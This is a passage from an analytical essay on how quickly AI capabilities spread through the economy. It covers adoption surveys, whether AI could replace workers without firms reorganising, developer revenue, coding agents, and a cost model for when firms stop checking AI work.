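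So AI has almost no production stage for a capability that spreads first among programmers or in a few professions. If employers everywhere want a capability in the same month, there is a production stage, but it is much shorter than the motor's. American factories took thirty years to increase their motor capacity about seventyfold, partly because owners were in no hurry to buy. If AI computing power continues to grow by a factor of 2.5 to 3.4 a year, it will increase seventyfold in three and a half to five years, even without any improvement in the models.

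## How fast do people and firms use a capability they already have access to?

A developer can give millions of existing customers a new AI capability within days, but the customers may take years to make much use of it. According to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*, in the second quarter of 2026, 39.2% of employed Americans used generative AI (which produces text, images or code) for work in a given week, but it assisted with only 6.3% of working hours.

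### How a new model reaches its users

Most people use a model through an app such as ChatGPT. Firms can also connect their own software to it through an API, an interface that sends requests to the model and returns its answers. Either way, the model usually runs in a data centre rather than on the customer's equipment, so the developer can switch to a better model while customers keep the same accounts, payment arrangements and connections.

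In May 2026, OpenAI began giving all ChatGPT users a new default model, GPT-5.5 Instant, and also offered it through the API, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes default ChatGPT more personal* (2026). Users didn't have to order or install anything, unlike the factory owners who bought electric motors. ChatGPT's paying customers could keep their old model for only three months, whereas factory owners could keep their old machinery for as long as they liked.

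Firms that already use a model through an API often switch quickly too. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* (2025) found that almost all paid use of Anthropic's models through OpenRouter moved to the newest one within two months. Google's customers there were slower. Gemini 2.0 Flash was still the most used Gemini model after several versions of Gemini 2.5 had come out, although its share had fallen below half within about a month. Phone software spreads at a similar speed. Apple's iOS 18 reached half of eligible iPhones in about five weeks and 70% in about five months.

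These customers had already built a product or a habit around a model, so they only had to switch models. If a capability lets people do something new, somebody first has to think of a use for it.

Developers also sometimes release a capability to only some customers at first. In September 2026 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that take on continuing tasks, only for subscribers to its expensive Pro plan. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Ortiz (*Dots opens up*, 2026) that Dots needed a lot of computing power and that a limited launch would help the company learn how people used them. On 2 December, after making its models more efficient, OpenAI added Dots to the cheaper Plus plan at no extra cost. The shortage of computing power had delayed access for Plus subscribers by no more than three months.

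### The reasoning models that few people chose

Narayanan and Kapoor judge diffusion by how many people use a capability, for how long and for what. Their main example of deployment without diffusion is ChatGPT's reasoning models, which users at first had to select from a menu. AI as Normal Technology reports that almost a year after OpenAI released these models, less than 1% of users used one on any given day. In August 2025, OpenAI released GPT-5, which could switch to a reasoning model automatically when a question needed one. Within days, daily use of reasoning models had risen from under 1% to 7% among free users and from 7% to 24% among Plus subscribers, according to Altman's figures, quoted in Willison (2025).

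The figure of under 1% therefore applied only to free users. Including paying users changes the total little, because there were few of them. Epoch AI estimates that about 5% of users had a paid subscription in April 2025. If that share still held in August, the proportion of all users who used a reasoning model on a given day rose from at most 1.3% to about 8%.

Plus subscribers are a better test than free users of whether access leads to use, because free users often face tight limits on the best models and some may have had little real access. Only 7% of Plus subscribers, who were paying for ChatGPT, used a reasoning model on a given day. Many people probably didn't know what the model menu was for, or didn't want to wait for a slower answer to a simple question.

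OpenAI more than tripled the share of Plus subscribers who used a reasoning model on a given day by changing the default, without persuading anyone to learn about reasoning models. This uptake was faster than any in the history of the factory motor. But the figures come from the first days after a launch, when people try things out, and they don't show whether the answers were more useful. Even after the change, about three quarters of Plus subscribers did not use a reasoning model on a given day.

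A developer can also use a default to take a capability away. In December 2025 OpenAI stopped automatically sending free users' harder questions to a reasoning model, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Defaults Free Users to Cheapest Model to Cut Back on Costs*. The Decoder's *OpenAI improves GPT-5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* reports that by August 2026 free users had no access to OpenAI's most advanced reasoning models. OpenAI replied that the free model, GPT-5.6 Luna, was better than the one it replaced, and The Decoder accepts that claim.

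Making on-the-job learning a default could spread it to only some users. If ChatGPT began to learn from corrections, everyone who already corrected it would benefit at once. But people who had never given it ongoing work would first have to decide to do so.

### The first 100 million users

ChatGPT reached 100 million users about two months after its launch in November 2022. A popular chart compares this with Instagram, Spotify, Netflix and other services, which took much longer, and Epoch AI includes the chart as evidence that people are adopting AI unusually fast.

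Narayanan and Kapoor call this chart perhaps the most misleading argument for rapid adoption. Facebook, Instagram and Twitter were of little use to people until their friends joined, whereas ChatGPT was useful to its first user. Spotify initially required an invitation, and Netflix started with a small catalogue and a subscription fee. The game Pokémon Go and the social network Threads grew at least as fast as ChatGPT, but Threads later proved somewhat disappointing. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work.

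They add that ChatGPT grew only from 100 million to about 200 million users in the following year, so the chart stops just before growth slowed. Growth later picked up again. Epoch AI quotes 110 million users in January 2024, 350 million that December and 500 million in April 2025. By July 2026, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Reaches 1 Billion Active Users as AI Becomes Daily Habit*, OpenAI's models had more than a billion active users. These counts may use different definitions of a user, but that would not explain such a large increase.

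Epoch AI has better evidence than the chart. It looked at how long household technologies such as telephones and microwaves took to reach American homes, and extended the trend to 2022. On that trend, a new product should have reached 10% of households in about 8 years and 30% in about 10.5 years. ChatGPT took just under two years to reach 10% of Americans as weekly users, and about six more months to reach 30%.

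The comparison is between individuals and households, and Epoch AI acknowledges that household electronics may be the wrong reference class. Families also had to buy the older products, and manufacturers had to make them. A free service that runs on phones people already own should spread faster than those products did, even if people learn new habits no faster than before. The figures are good evidence that software removes much of the wait before first use, which may be a bigger gain than Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge. They provide little evidence about how long people then take to reorganise their work.

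### How many people and firms use AI?

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?* (2026) brings together several surveys. It reports that 62% of people in the United States used generative AI in May 2026, for work or in their personal lives. Nearly 90% of these users said they used it every week, but only about a quarter of them, or about 15% of all people, said they used it every day.

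For *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026) added questions about AI to a Census Bureau survey of American businesses between November 2025 and early 2026. They found that 18% of firms used AI in at least one business function. When they weighted firms by number of employees, the share was 32%. Among the firms that used AI, 57% used it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, strategy, or IT.

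The sample included about 1.2 million businesses, but only around 10% of those asked to respond did so, giving about 117,000 responses. Bonney and colleagues report that the share of firms using AI was still about 18% in April 2026, and that it should rise to about 22% by the autumn if firms' expectations are right. Firms have predicted this fairly well before. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) reports that at the beginning of 2025 about 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and that the adoption rate at the end of June was in line with those plans.

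Allen, writing for the Federal Reserve, compares this survey with two others. In the Real-Time Population Survey, working-age adults report their own use, and in the Survey of Business Uncertainty, senior executives report on their firms.

| Survey | Who answers | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census Bureau, December 2025 | Businesses of all sizes | Firms that use AI in any function | 18% |
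| Real-Time Population Survey, November 2025 | Individuals | Workers who use generative AI for their jobs | 41% |
| Survey of Business Uncertainty, November 2025 | Senior executives | Workers whose firm uses AI | 78% |

### Why the surveys disagree

All three results could be true at once. Suppose an economy has ten firms, nine with 5 employees each and one with 180. If only the large firm has adopted AI, and half of its employees use it, then 10% of firms have adopted AI, 40% of workers use it, and 80% of workers are employed by a firm that has adopted it. American employment is also concentrated in large firms. According to Allen, firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9% of the total but have 56% of the employees.

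Allen thinks that such differences in sampling and counting are the main reason for the disagreement. But weighting by employment raises the Census figure only from 18% to 32%, which closes less than a quarter of the gap to 78%. John Haltiwanger, one of Bonney's co-authors, offers another explanation in the Richmond Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption* (2026). The surveys of executives include many large firms in industries that use AI heavily, such as finance and information, while restaurants, hotels and transport companies use much less. When he and his colleagues selected similar firms from the Census data, they found adoption rates between 50% and 70%.

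Measured adoption also depends heavily on how the survey question is worded. Until late 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services", so a firm that used it only to write advertisements might reasonably have answered no. When the bureau began asking about any business function in November 2025, measured adoption jumped from about 10% to 17%, according to the St. Louis Fed's *Measuring AI Adoption among Firms* (2026), but almost none of that rise was new use of AI.

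Even 17% may be too low. European surveys ask firms whether they use any of eight listed AI technologies, and about five times as many firms say yes as say they use AI in production. The St. Louis Fed calculates that if American firms followed the same pattern, about 34% would have been using AI for some purpose in early 2025. But executives may overstate their use of AI because investors and colleagues expect them to use it.

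Estimates for individuals vary just as widely. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts adoption in the United States at 28.3%, less than half of the Digital Economy Lab's figure. It also reports that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years. The 28.3% and 53% figures almost certainly come from different measures, because the report singles out the United Arab Emirates for high adoption at about 53%. The Digital Economy Lab notes that two surveys of use at work show continued growth towards 50% of workers, while a third shows a decline.

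### Workers who use AI when their firm has not adopted it

An office worker can open ChatGPT in a browser without asking anyone to buy it, whereas a weaver in 1900 could not bring her own electric motor to the mill. Bonney and colleagues found that employees used AI for some tasks in 23% of firms, while 18% of firms used it in a business function.

TinyFish's *AI diffusion through two channels* breaks down the same data. In 14.4% of firms, the business had adopted AI and its workers used it. In 6.8%, workers used AI but the business had not adopted it, and in 2.5%, the business had adopted AI but its workers did not use it. Some of the 6.8% is probably due to the question about workers covering six months, while the one about business functions covered two weeks.

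Haltiwanger's explanation is that managers often know that employees use AI for emails and similar work, but don't require it or count it as part of how the firm operates. In other firms, the person who fills in the survey may not know whether employees use AI. Between 10 and 11% of Census respondents answered "do not know" when asked about AI in late 2025.

Hidden use could be larger than the Census figures suggest. In the Census survey, firms that reported some use by employees employed 41% of workers. In the Real-Time Population Survey, 41% of workers said they used AI. Both figures could be right only if practically everyone in those firms used AI and nobody elsewhere did. The surveys don't cover exactly the same workers, since the Census Bureau leaves out farms and public employers, but firms probably don't know about some of their employees' use. Allen doubts that secret use still explains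 much of the difference between surveys, because so many executives now report that their firms use AI. His argument applies better to large firms, where most workers are, than to the small ones that make up most of the Census sample.

Employers still influence how much their workers use AI. In *Mind the Gap*, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found that adoption in Europe and the United States was closely linked to how firms managed their staff and whether they encouraged workers to use AI. The link may run in both directions, because a firm whose staff are enthusiastic about AI has more reason to encourage its use.

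Informal use can start much sooner than a firm's formal adoption, but it leaves more of the work unchanged. An employee who drafts emails with AI may finish earlier, while the firm keeps the same roles and procedures. In Bonney's study, two thirds of the firms that used AI did so only to help people with existing tasks, and 2% of firms reported cutting jobs because of it. The study linked job losses to AI in business functions and to investment in changing operations. After accounting for those, it found no link between job losses and workers' own use of AI.

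### How much do they use it?

The FRED Blog's figures come from the Real-Time Population Survey, which asks workers how much of their time AI assists with and how much it saves. Between the third quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the share of employed adults who had used generative AI for work in the past week rose from 28.2% to 39.2%. AI-assisted work rose from 4.1% to 6.3% of working hours, and the time saved rose from 1.6% to 2.2%.

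Dividing the assisted hours by the number of users gives a rough figure for each person. If users work average hours, AI now assists with about 16% of their working time, or a little over six hours in a 40-hour week, and saves them about two hours. The share was between 14 and 15% in 2024, so most of the growth in assisted hours came from new users, not from heavier use by each one. The figures rely on workers' own estimates, and few people know exactly how long a task would have taken without help.

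In his 2025 slides, Narayanan gave a range of 0.5 to 3.5% for the share of working hours spent using AI. Use is now above that range, but the survey's estimate for 2024 was already 4.1%, so part of the difference comes from differing estimates rather than growth.

Executives use AI less than this, or count their use more narrowly. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and Bloom, 2026) found that more than two thirds of senior executives regularly used AI, but that they averaged only 1.5 hours a week. Nine in ten reported that it had made no difference to employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three.

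AI use is also spread thinly across tasks. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, according to the St. Louis Fed's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). But at least half of workers use it in only 40% of occupations, and fewer than 3% of job tasks reach that level of use. If AI could learn on the job tomorrow, many workers would already be familiar with AI tools, but few would have a whole part of their job ready to hand over.

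People change how they use AI after they start. OpenAI says that after six months its users send 50% more messages a day and use ChatGPT for twice as many kinds of work, though people who find it useless may have stopped by then. *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (Appel, McCrory and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of conversations in which users handed a complete task to Anthropic's model Claude rose from 27% to 39% in eight months. The researchers could not tell whether users had learned to delegate or the models had become better at the work.

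Anthropic gave Claude web search in March 2025. Appel and colleagues report that by August, the share of use that involved searching databases and other sources had risen from 0.03% to 0.49%. The share grew sixteenfold but was still only about one conversation in two hundred.

Lower prices might not speed up business use much. In Anthropic's API data, the most common business tasks tended to cost more than the less common ones, and demand responded only weakly to price. Appel and colleagues suspect that a lack of context is a bigger obstacle, because a model needs information that many firms have never collected in a usable form. An AI that learned on the job might be able to gather some of that information itself.

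### Agents in 2026

AI agents are the closest thing to a recent test, because they can do work that a chatbot could only help with. The AI Index reports that in nearly every business function, fewer than 10% of organisations used agents in 2025.

Use of AI agents grew quickly in 2026, at least among programmers. Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, went from 5 million weekly users at the end of May to about 8 million in mid-July, according to The Next Web (2026). On 9 July OpenAI launched ChatGPT Work, an agent for other office work, and extended it to most of its paid plans within days. Use of OpenAI's agents rose about 2.5 times in the week after it released GPT-5.6, the model behind ChatGPT Work. The company also repeatedly reset its usage limits to encourage people to try the agents. A better model can evidently raise use within days among people who already have a purpose for it.

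By late July OpenAI's work agents had about 10 million users, or roughly 1% of the people using its models. More than a million of them used Codex for something other than software development. Both figures are according to the company, and the 1% understates interest among people with full access, because ChatGPT Work started on paid plans. The small number of users is consistent with agents' large share of computing power, since one person can keep an agent busy for hours.

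Dots come closer to on-the-job learning, because OpenAI designed them to take on continuing responsibilities and learn how each user likes things done. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) describes them and Meta's rival product as assistants that can complete tasks without being asked. According to OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, dots are now on by default for large organisations with an Enterprise plan. An employee there may have a dot without asking for one, but still has to choose its responsibilities and which accounts it may open.

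## Could an AI with human-like skills take over jobs without reorganisation?

Firms regularly hire people without reorganising. If an AI could join a firm in the same way, the last stage of diffusion might take only a few months, while the AI settled in. That stage took factory owners decades when they switched to electric motors. Sceptics answer that much of what a newcomer needs to know isn't written down, and that a firm that could use one more worker may not need a thousand.

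### Helping, taking over a task, filling a job

In an accounts department that pays suppliers' invoices, an AI might help a clerk by drafting an email about a wrong amount. A more capable one could take over a whole task, such as matching every invoice to an order and listing those that disagree. To fill the clerk's job, it would also have to learn that one supplier always bills a month late and that the warehouse manager never signs anything on a Friday, and ask somebody about unfamiliar problems.

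A firm can start using an AI assistant with almost no reorganisation. Handing over a task takes more work, because someone has to separate it from the rest of the job, describe a good result and connect the AI to the right systems. Only an AI that could fill the whole job would be a drop-in replacement, and it might take less preparation than handing over a single task, since it could find out for itself what the job involved.

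Most firms that use AI still use it only as an assistant, but the best agents can now do whole tasks. Ethan Mollick, who studies AI and work at the Wharton School, tried Google's Gemini 3 in November 2025 and concluded that people were starting to direct AI's work instead of fixing its mistakes (quoted in Willison, 2025). He still thought the model needed a manager to guide and check it. A new clerk also needs a manager, and a drop-in replacement would have to need no more managing than the clerk does.

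### The argument for drop-in replacement

Patel's case in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* builds on Steven Byrnes's comparison with skilled, entrepreneurial immigrants. It has five steps:

1. Skilled people from elsewhere can start useful work in a firm that has not reorganised around them.
2. An AI with the same skills, including the ability to learn a job, could do so too.
3. Employers would find it easier to take on than a person, because it could read the firm's messages and files in minutes, share what its copies had learned and remove the risk of a bad hire.
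4. They would therefore spend trillions of dollars a year on it.
5. They spend far less than that on today's AI, so today's AI must lack the skills.

The conclusion contradicts the common view that AI is already capable enough and firms are just slow, which Patel dismisses as "cope for missing capabilities". He describes a dinner where a biologist said her recent work involved deciding whether dots on slides were macrophages, a type of immune cell. An AI researcher answered that this was a textbook problem and that training a model for it would be easy. Patel thinks this misses why people are worth employing. The biologist can learn each small task from a few remarks, whereas no laboratory would profit from training one model for the way it prepares its own slides and then another for the next task.

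### Do skilled immigrants fit in at once?

Skilled immigrants do well on the whole, but many need time to integrate. *Skill-based immigration, economic integration, and economic performance*, an article from the labour research institute IZA, reports that they have better job prospects than people admitted for family or humanitarian reasons. It also describes "serious challenges" to their economic integration and recommends that countries combine immigration policies with integration policies.

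A foreign doctor may have to requalify before treating anyone, and an employer may not know how to judge a degree from an unfamiliar university. These immigrants have human-level skills, so the comparison behind Patel's conclusion about missing ability includes capable workers who start slowly for other reasons.

An AI that took over jobs without reorganisation would also rely on job descriptions, contracts, pay scales and managers that the economy has already adapted to human workers. An AI worker needs its own account on each system, a person who answers for its mistakes and a rule about who may see what it learns. A firm could set these up once and reuse them, so the first AI worker would take far more work to set up than the tenth.

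Byrnes's word "entrepreneurial" suggests that AI could bypass existing firms. Immigrants who cannot find a suitable employer sometimes start a business, and someone could start one staffed mostly by AI. A new firm would have no old routines to change, but it would still have to win customers from existing firms, which could take years even if its costs were much lower.

### What nobody has written down

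Mollick gives the best-known reasons for doubting that AI workers could fit into existing organisations. In *The Bitter Lesson versus The Garbage Can* he describes research by Ruthanne Huising on teams whose employers asked them to map how their company really worked. The teams found duplicated effort, semi-official ways of getting things done and whole processes whose results nobody used. After a manager walked him through the map, one chief executive laid his head on the table and admitted that his understanding of the company was imaginary. An AI that had read every official document in that company would have had a similarly poor understanding of how it worked.

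Ordinary automation needs clear rules and defined processes. Mollick argues that firms like this one have to discover their real processes first and then build AI tools for particular uses, which is slow. In a more recent piece for *The Economist*, which Microsoft summarises, he blames cautious procedures, IT controls and the urge to fit AI into existing structures. These are easier to fix than a reliance on unwritten knowledge, because a chief executive who is losing customers to a rival can quickly relax an IT policy but cannot order staff to write down everything they know.

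Unwritten knowledge is a serious obstacle for today's models, but it would be a much weaker one for an AI that learned on the job. New employees pick up what nobody has written down, and an AI with the same ability could too, if it had the same opportunities. But people learn by overhearing remarks and watching each other work, and an AI would miss most of this if it saw only messages and documents. Employees might also be less willing to train an AI than a new colleague, because the AI may be more likely to replace them.

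Mollick offers a counter-argument himself. The computer scientist Richard Sutton observed in 2019 that AI researchers had repeatedly tried to build human expertise into their programs, and that general methods with more computing power had repeatedly done better. Google's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, without any of the human strategy that programmers had encoded in earlier systems. Mollick suggests that firms might likewise define a good sales report and let the AI find its own way to produce one, ignoring how they produce it now.

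In July 2025 he asked two agents for the same chart of chess ratings. One was built around detailed handwritten instructions, and the other was trained by OpenAI on the quality of finished work. OpenAI's agent found better sources and produced a working spreadsheet, while the other's contained errors. One request proves little, and a chart is much easier to judge than a year of a department's work. AlphaZero could also play any number of games with clear results, whereas a firm has only one sales year at a time and its managers may disagree about whether it went well. A consultant who commented on the essay adds that an apparently pointless meeting may be what keeps a team together.

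Mollick also accepts that ability matters. In Sana Labs' interview *Ethan Mollick*, he calls everything "downstream of AI abilities" and names their unevenness as one reason AI is hard to integrate. He and Patel are therefore closer than their slogans suggest. They differ mainly over how much trouble would remain once the abilities were no longer uneven.

### How long does a newcomer take?

Patel's rule of thumb is that a new hire takes at least six months to be any net help. The time surely varies between a warehouse and a law firm, but if his figure is roughly right, reading fast would save only part of it.

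As an invented example, suppose a new accounts clerk takes 26 weeks to train. Reading and formal training take three weeks, questions and corrections from colleagues take ten, and the other thirteen are spent waiting to see a full quarter, including the closing of the books. An AI that finished the reading and formal training in minutes would still need 23 weeks. If it also needed only half as much help from colleagues, it would need 18. It would have to wait for the quarter to end, although it might be able to practise on records from earlier quarters.

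Copying reduces the total settling-in time far more than reading does. Twenty human clerks would need a total of 520 weeks to settle in. With twenty copies of an AI, only the first would need to spend 18 weeks learning, because the other nineteen could start with everything it had learned. A firm with thousands of people in similar jobs would gain most from this, and a small firm with one bookkeeper would gain nothing.

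Patel also expects copies to pool their experience more widely. He likes the researcher Beren Millidge's suggestion that agents might do different jobs and bring what they learn back to a central model. This seems plausible within one firm, but harder between firms, because clients have secrets to protect and two accounts departments may have taught their clerks contradictory rules.

### The risk of a bad hire

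Patel compares hiring to a "market for lemons", in which buyers can't tell good products from bad ones before they pay. Employers can learn only a limited amount from an interview, and firing someone is expensive. Starting another copy of a proven AI avoids most of the risk of a bad hire.

An AI that learned on the job would keep only part of this advantage. After six months in a sales department, a copy would no longer be the model that the employer tested, and it might have picked up bad habits along with good ones. The employer could go back to an earlier version, which is impossible with a person, but would lose whatever the copy had learned since.

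A flaw in a popular model would also be in every copy, so it would appear in thousands of offices in the same week, whereas a careless clerk makes mistakes in only one. Large employers might therefore introduce even a well-tested AI more gradually than they would hire people.

### A few workers or a few million?

Patel points out that companies hire lots of people all the time, but most hires fill a vacancy and join a team whose manager has time for one more person. An AI workforce could be much larger than the number of vacancies.

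A firm with 500 employees might have 50 managers who can each spare five hours a week. Together they could supervise 125 AI workers if each needed two hours of instruction and review a week, or 1,000 if each needed fifteen minutes. The number of AI workers a firm can absorb therefore depends heavily on how much checking their work needs. Wharton's *From Asking to Doing* describes a growing group of heavy users who already run three or more agents at once, but this is still far from each person running a whole department of them.

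Besides managers' time, the amount of work a firm has limits how much AI labour it can use. An accounts department has a certain number of invoices to pay, and a thousand extra clerks would not give it more. To use AI clerks, the firm would have to dismiss the clerks it had or find new things for the AI to do. Economies as a whole have no fixed amount of work. Growing populations have always found more, but they needed new firms, new products and usually many years.

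Epoch AI thought OpenAI could run 7 million digital workers in 2025. They would add 7% to America's knowledge workers, far more than skilled immigration adds in a year, so the experience of individual immigrants is weak evidence of how an economy would cope. It might cope well if AI workers could also manage each other and set up their own work, but that requires rather more than the skills of a good new employee.

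### What developers' revenue shows

To support his claim about missing ability, Patel wrote in December 2025 that knowledge workers around the world earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, about 10,000 times AI developers' revenue.

That was too pessimistic even then. According to company statements collected in Willison (2026), Anthropic's run-rate revenue, which scales up recent sales to a full year, was about $9 billion at the end of 2025. That would be 10,000 times too small only if knowledge workers earned $90 trillion a year, which is most of what the whole world produces. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reports $81 Billion Run-Rate Revenue as of Oct. 31, 2026* (2026) reports that the run-rate has since reached about $81 billion. The table assumes that knowledge workers earn $30 trillion a year.

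| Yearly revenue | Amount | How many times smaller than wages |
|---|---|---|
| Implied by Patel's comparison, December 2025 | $3 billion | 10,000 |
| Anthropic alone, end of 2025 | $9 billion | 3,300 |
| Anthropic alone, end of October 2026 | $81 billion | 370 |
| If all its rivals together earned the same again | $162 billion | 185 |

A growing company's run-rate is higher than its actual sales, but Anthropic's sales were not far behind. ABC News' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026) reports third-quarter revenue of $17 billion, or $68 billion a year at that pace.

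Anthropic's customers increased their spending ninefold in ten months, although no developer had released an AI that learns a job as an employee does. The lack of on-the-job learning therefore can't explain all of the gap that Patel saw. Better models explain part of the increase, as he would expect, and customers catching up with older models may explain another part, but revenue alone can't separate the two. Patel predicted that developers would start to earn hundreds of billions by 2030, after significant progress on on-the-job learning. They may well do so sooner and with less progress.

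The increase also suggests that organisations don't always move slowly. About 250 customers had each brought Anthropic at least $10 million over the twelve months to September 2026, according to EconoTimes. That would pay for 100 employees at $100,000 each, so these customers were doing more than trying it out. Existing business relationships probably helped. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*, notes that nearly half of Anthropic's revenue came through online marketplaces run by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where many firms already had accounts. The top five customers accounted for about a quarter of revenue, and some large customers may build Claude into their own products, so the revenue figures don't show how widely firms have changed their work.

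Growth has also slowed. Anthropic's run-rate rose more than fivefold between the end of 2025 and May 2026, but only 1.7-fold between May and the end of October. Extrapolating from the first five months would have overestimated growth in the next five, whether the slowdown came from customers running out of uses or Anthropic running short of chips.

Comparing AI revenue with wages is a doubtful way to measure how much work AI has taken over. If AI did a tenth of all knowledge work at a tenth of the usual cost, developers would collect 1% of the wage bill, or $300 billion. Because competition pushes prices down, their revenue could stay far below wages even after AI had replaced many workers. Patel's comparison is good evidence that AI has not taken over most knowledge work, which hardly anyone disputes, but weak evidence about why.

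### Software development as a test

AI has come closest to joining a workforce in programming. Anthropic released Claude Code, an agent that writes, runs and corrects programs, to the public in mid-2025. Within six months it was earning $1 billion a year, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. By February 2026 it was earning more than $2.5 billion a year, over twice as much as at the start of 2026, and the number of weekly users had also doubled, according to Axios' *Anthropic raises $30B at $380B valuation* (2026). Since users and revenue grew at a similar rate, most of the new money probably came from new users. In June, SiliconANGLE (2026) listed Claude Code among the main contributors to Anthropic's growth.

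People are also giving agents larger pieces of work. Wharton reports that the share of users who had assigned an agent a task that would take a person a full working day grew nearly tenfold in 2026, from a starting share that was presumably tiny.

Software firms adopted these agents without a long reorganisation first, which supports Patel. But years earlier they had organised their work in a way that happens to suit a fast, unreliable newcomer. Programmers keep every past version of their code, so they can undo a mistake in seconds. They discuss changes in writing and review each other's work before it goes live, and many open-source projects accept contributions from strangers. Far more of what a newcomer needs to know is written down than in the average office. The rapid adoption of coding agents therefore fits Mollick's account about as well as Patel's.

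Three conditions made uptake easier in programming. The work is entirely digital, so an agent doesn't need a body to do it. Automatic tests catch many errors within minutes and give AI developers a clear signal for training models. Most places don't require a licence to write software. A few other occupations meet all three conditions, at least in part.

| Occupation | Is the work digital? | Can a computer test the result? | Free of licensing? |
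|---|---|---|---|
| Software development | Yes | Often | Yes |
| Data analysis | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Bookkeeping | Mostly | Partly, since accounts must balance | Mostly, though auditors need a licence |
| Translation | Yes | Hardly | Mostly |
| Customer support | Mostly | Partly, by whether the customer complains again | Yes |
| Legal advice | Mostly | Hardly | No |
| Medicine | Partly | Rarely, and often late | No |

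Data analysis and bookkeeping look most like programming on this list, and medicine least. The conditions help but aren't essential. Wharton finds that the heaviest users of Codex now rely on it to draft documents, analyse data and coordinate projects. Many of them may be programmers handing over the rest of their own jobs, which is easier than persuading a different profession to start using it.

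Wharton also reports that fewer than 1% of everyday consumers use agents like Codex, compared with 17% of users inside companies and nearly everyone at OpenAI. It concludes that adoption depends less on the technology than on how well an organisation supports it. The tools are much the same for everyone, so a general lack of AI ability cannot explain the differences. But OpenAI is full of programmers, and ordinary consumers have little reason to run a coding agent. A comparison between two firms that do the same work would be more convincing.

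Few ChatGPT subscribers chose a reasoning model, even though it was one click away in the model menu. This is clearer evidence that people can be slow to adopt an ability that AI already has. Slow diffusion is therefore real, even if Patel is right that many people use it as an excuse.

### The months after on-the-job learning arrives

Neither side expects much from a weak first version, but their predictions differ for an AI that learned jobs as well as people do.

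Patel thinks employers would start buying such an AI at once in every kind of office, including those with chaotic records, because it would ask questions and work out the rest. It should become useful in a new firm sooner than a human recruit, and later copies should be useful on their first day. Spending would rise towards trillions of dollars a year.

Mollick's account and Narayanan and Kapoor's scepticism imply a much more uneven pattern. Programmers and others with well-documented work would adopt such an AI within months, while most firms ran trials and argued about access and responsibility. Firms that did adopt it might see little benefit at first or even lose money. Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, calls this a J-curve. Results dip before they improve because a firm has to pay for reorganisation before benefiting from it.

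An early sign would be how quickly the AI became useful in badly organised firms. If it took about as long in a muddled accounts department as in a software company, unwritten knowledge would have proved a small obstacle. If it needed a team of consultants in every new office, Mollick would have been right.

Total spending would be harder to interpret, because a shortage of chips could hold it down even if employers were eager to spend more. Prices would help to distinguish a chip shortage from slow adoption by firms. If firms wanted far more AI workers than developers could run, the price of using them should stay high and customers should have to wait. If the price fell and developers still had spare capacity, the firms themselves would be causing the delay.

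## How reliable must an AI be before it can work unchecked?

An AI is reliable enough to work unchecked when its mistakes would cost less than checking for them. That might allow one mistake in a hundred tasks in routine office work, but only one in a hundred thousand where a mistake could cost a million dollars. Until an AI is that reliable, a firm can use only as much of it as its staff have time to check, which slows the capability's spread.

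### When does it pay to stop checking?

Suppose an AI gets a share e of its tasks wrong. Checking whether a task was done correctly costs c, the verification cost. Repairing a detected error costs r, and an undetected error causes a loss L.

Without checks, each task costs the firm eL on average in undetected errors. With checks, the firm pays c every time and r whenever there is something to repair, which comes to c + er. Unchecked work is cheaper when eL is less than c + er, or in other words when:

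e < c ÷ (L − r)

If an accounts department spends $10 checking a payment and $50 correcting a wrong one, and loses $1,000 when a wrong payment goes out, checking saves money only when the error rate is above 10 ÷ 950, or about 1%. At an error rate of 2%, the department would lose an average of $20 per payment without checks and spend $11 with them. At 0.5%, it would lose $5 without checks and spend $10.25 with them.

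This assumes that reviewers catch every error. If they catch only half, their work is worth half as much, and the department should stop paying for it once the error rate falls to 2.1%. Reviewers may also get worse as the AI gets better. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers, warns in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) that supervising a partly automated car is so monotonous that drivers' attention flags, and that many drivers trust the technology too much.

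### How gradual improvement can change work suddenly

Suppose the AI in the accounts department starts with an error rate of 8%, which halves every year. For almost three years the department checks every payment, and the improvement saves only a little work correcting errors. Then the rate falls below the threshold and the department stops checking, even though the AI improved no faster that year than in the others.

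Checked and unchecked work cost the same at the point where the AI becomes just reliable enough to work unchecked, so costs don't jump there. But reviewers no longer limit how many payments the AI can handle, so the department can give it ten times as many without hiring anyone. This can happen without the AI gaining any missing capability.

The threshold differs greatly between kinds of work, though. The table keeps the same costs for checking and repair and changes only the loss.

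| Loss from an undetected error | Error rate below which unchecked work is cheaper | Time to reach it from 8%, halving every year |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 20% | Already reached |
| $1,000 | 1.05% | About 3 years |
| $10,000 | 0.1% | A little over 6 years |
| $1,000,000 | 0.001% | About 13 years |

Steady improvement would therefore change one kind of work after another, and the economy might change quite smoothly. Adding a missing capability could make many of these changes happen at once. If on-the-job learning cut the error rate from 8% to 0.8% everywhere at once, all work with a possible loss between about $175 and $1,300 would cross the threshold for unchecked work at the same time.

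Crossing the reliability threshold might still not be enough. In their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor call capability thresholds necessary but not always sufficient for real-world effects. They point to air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology although the cost of not modernising it has become enormous.

### Checking only the doubtful cases

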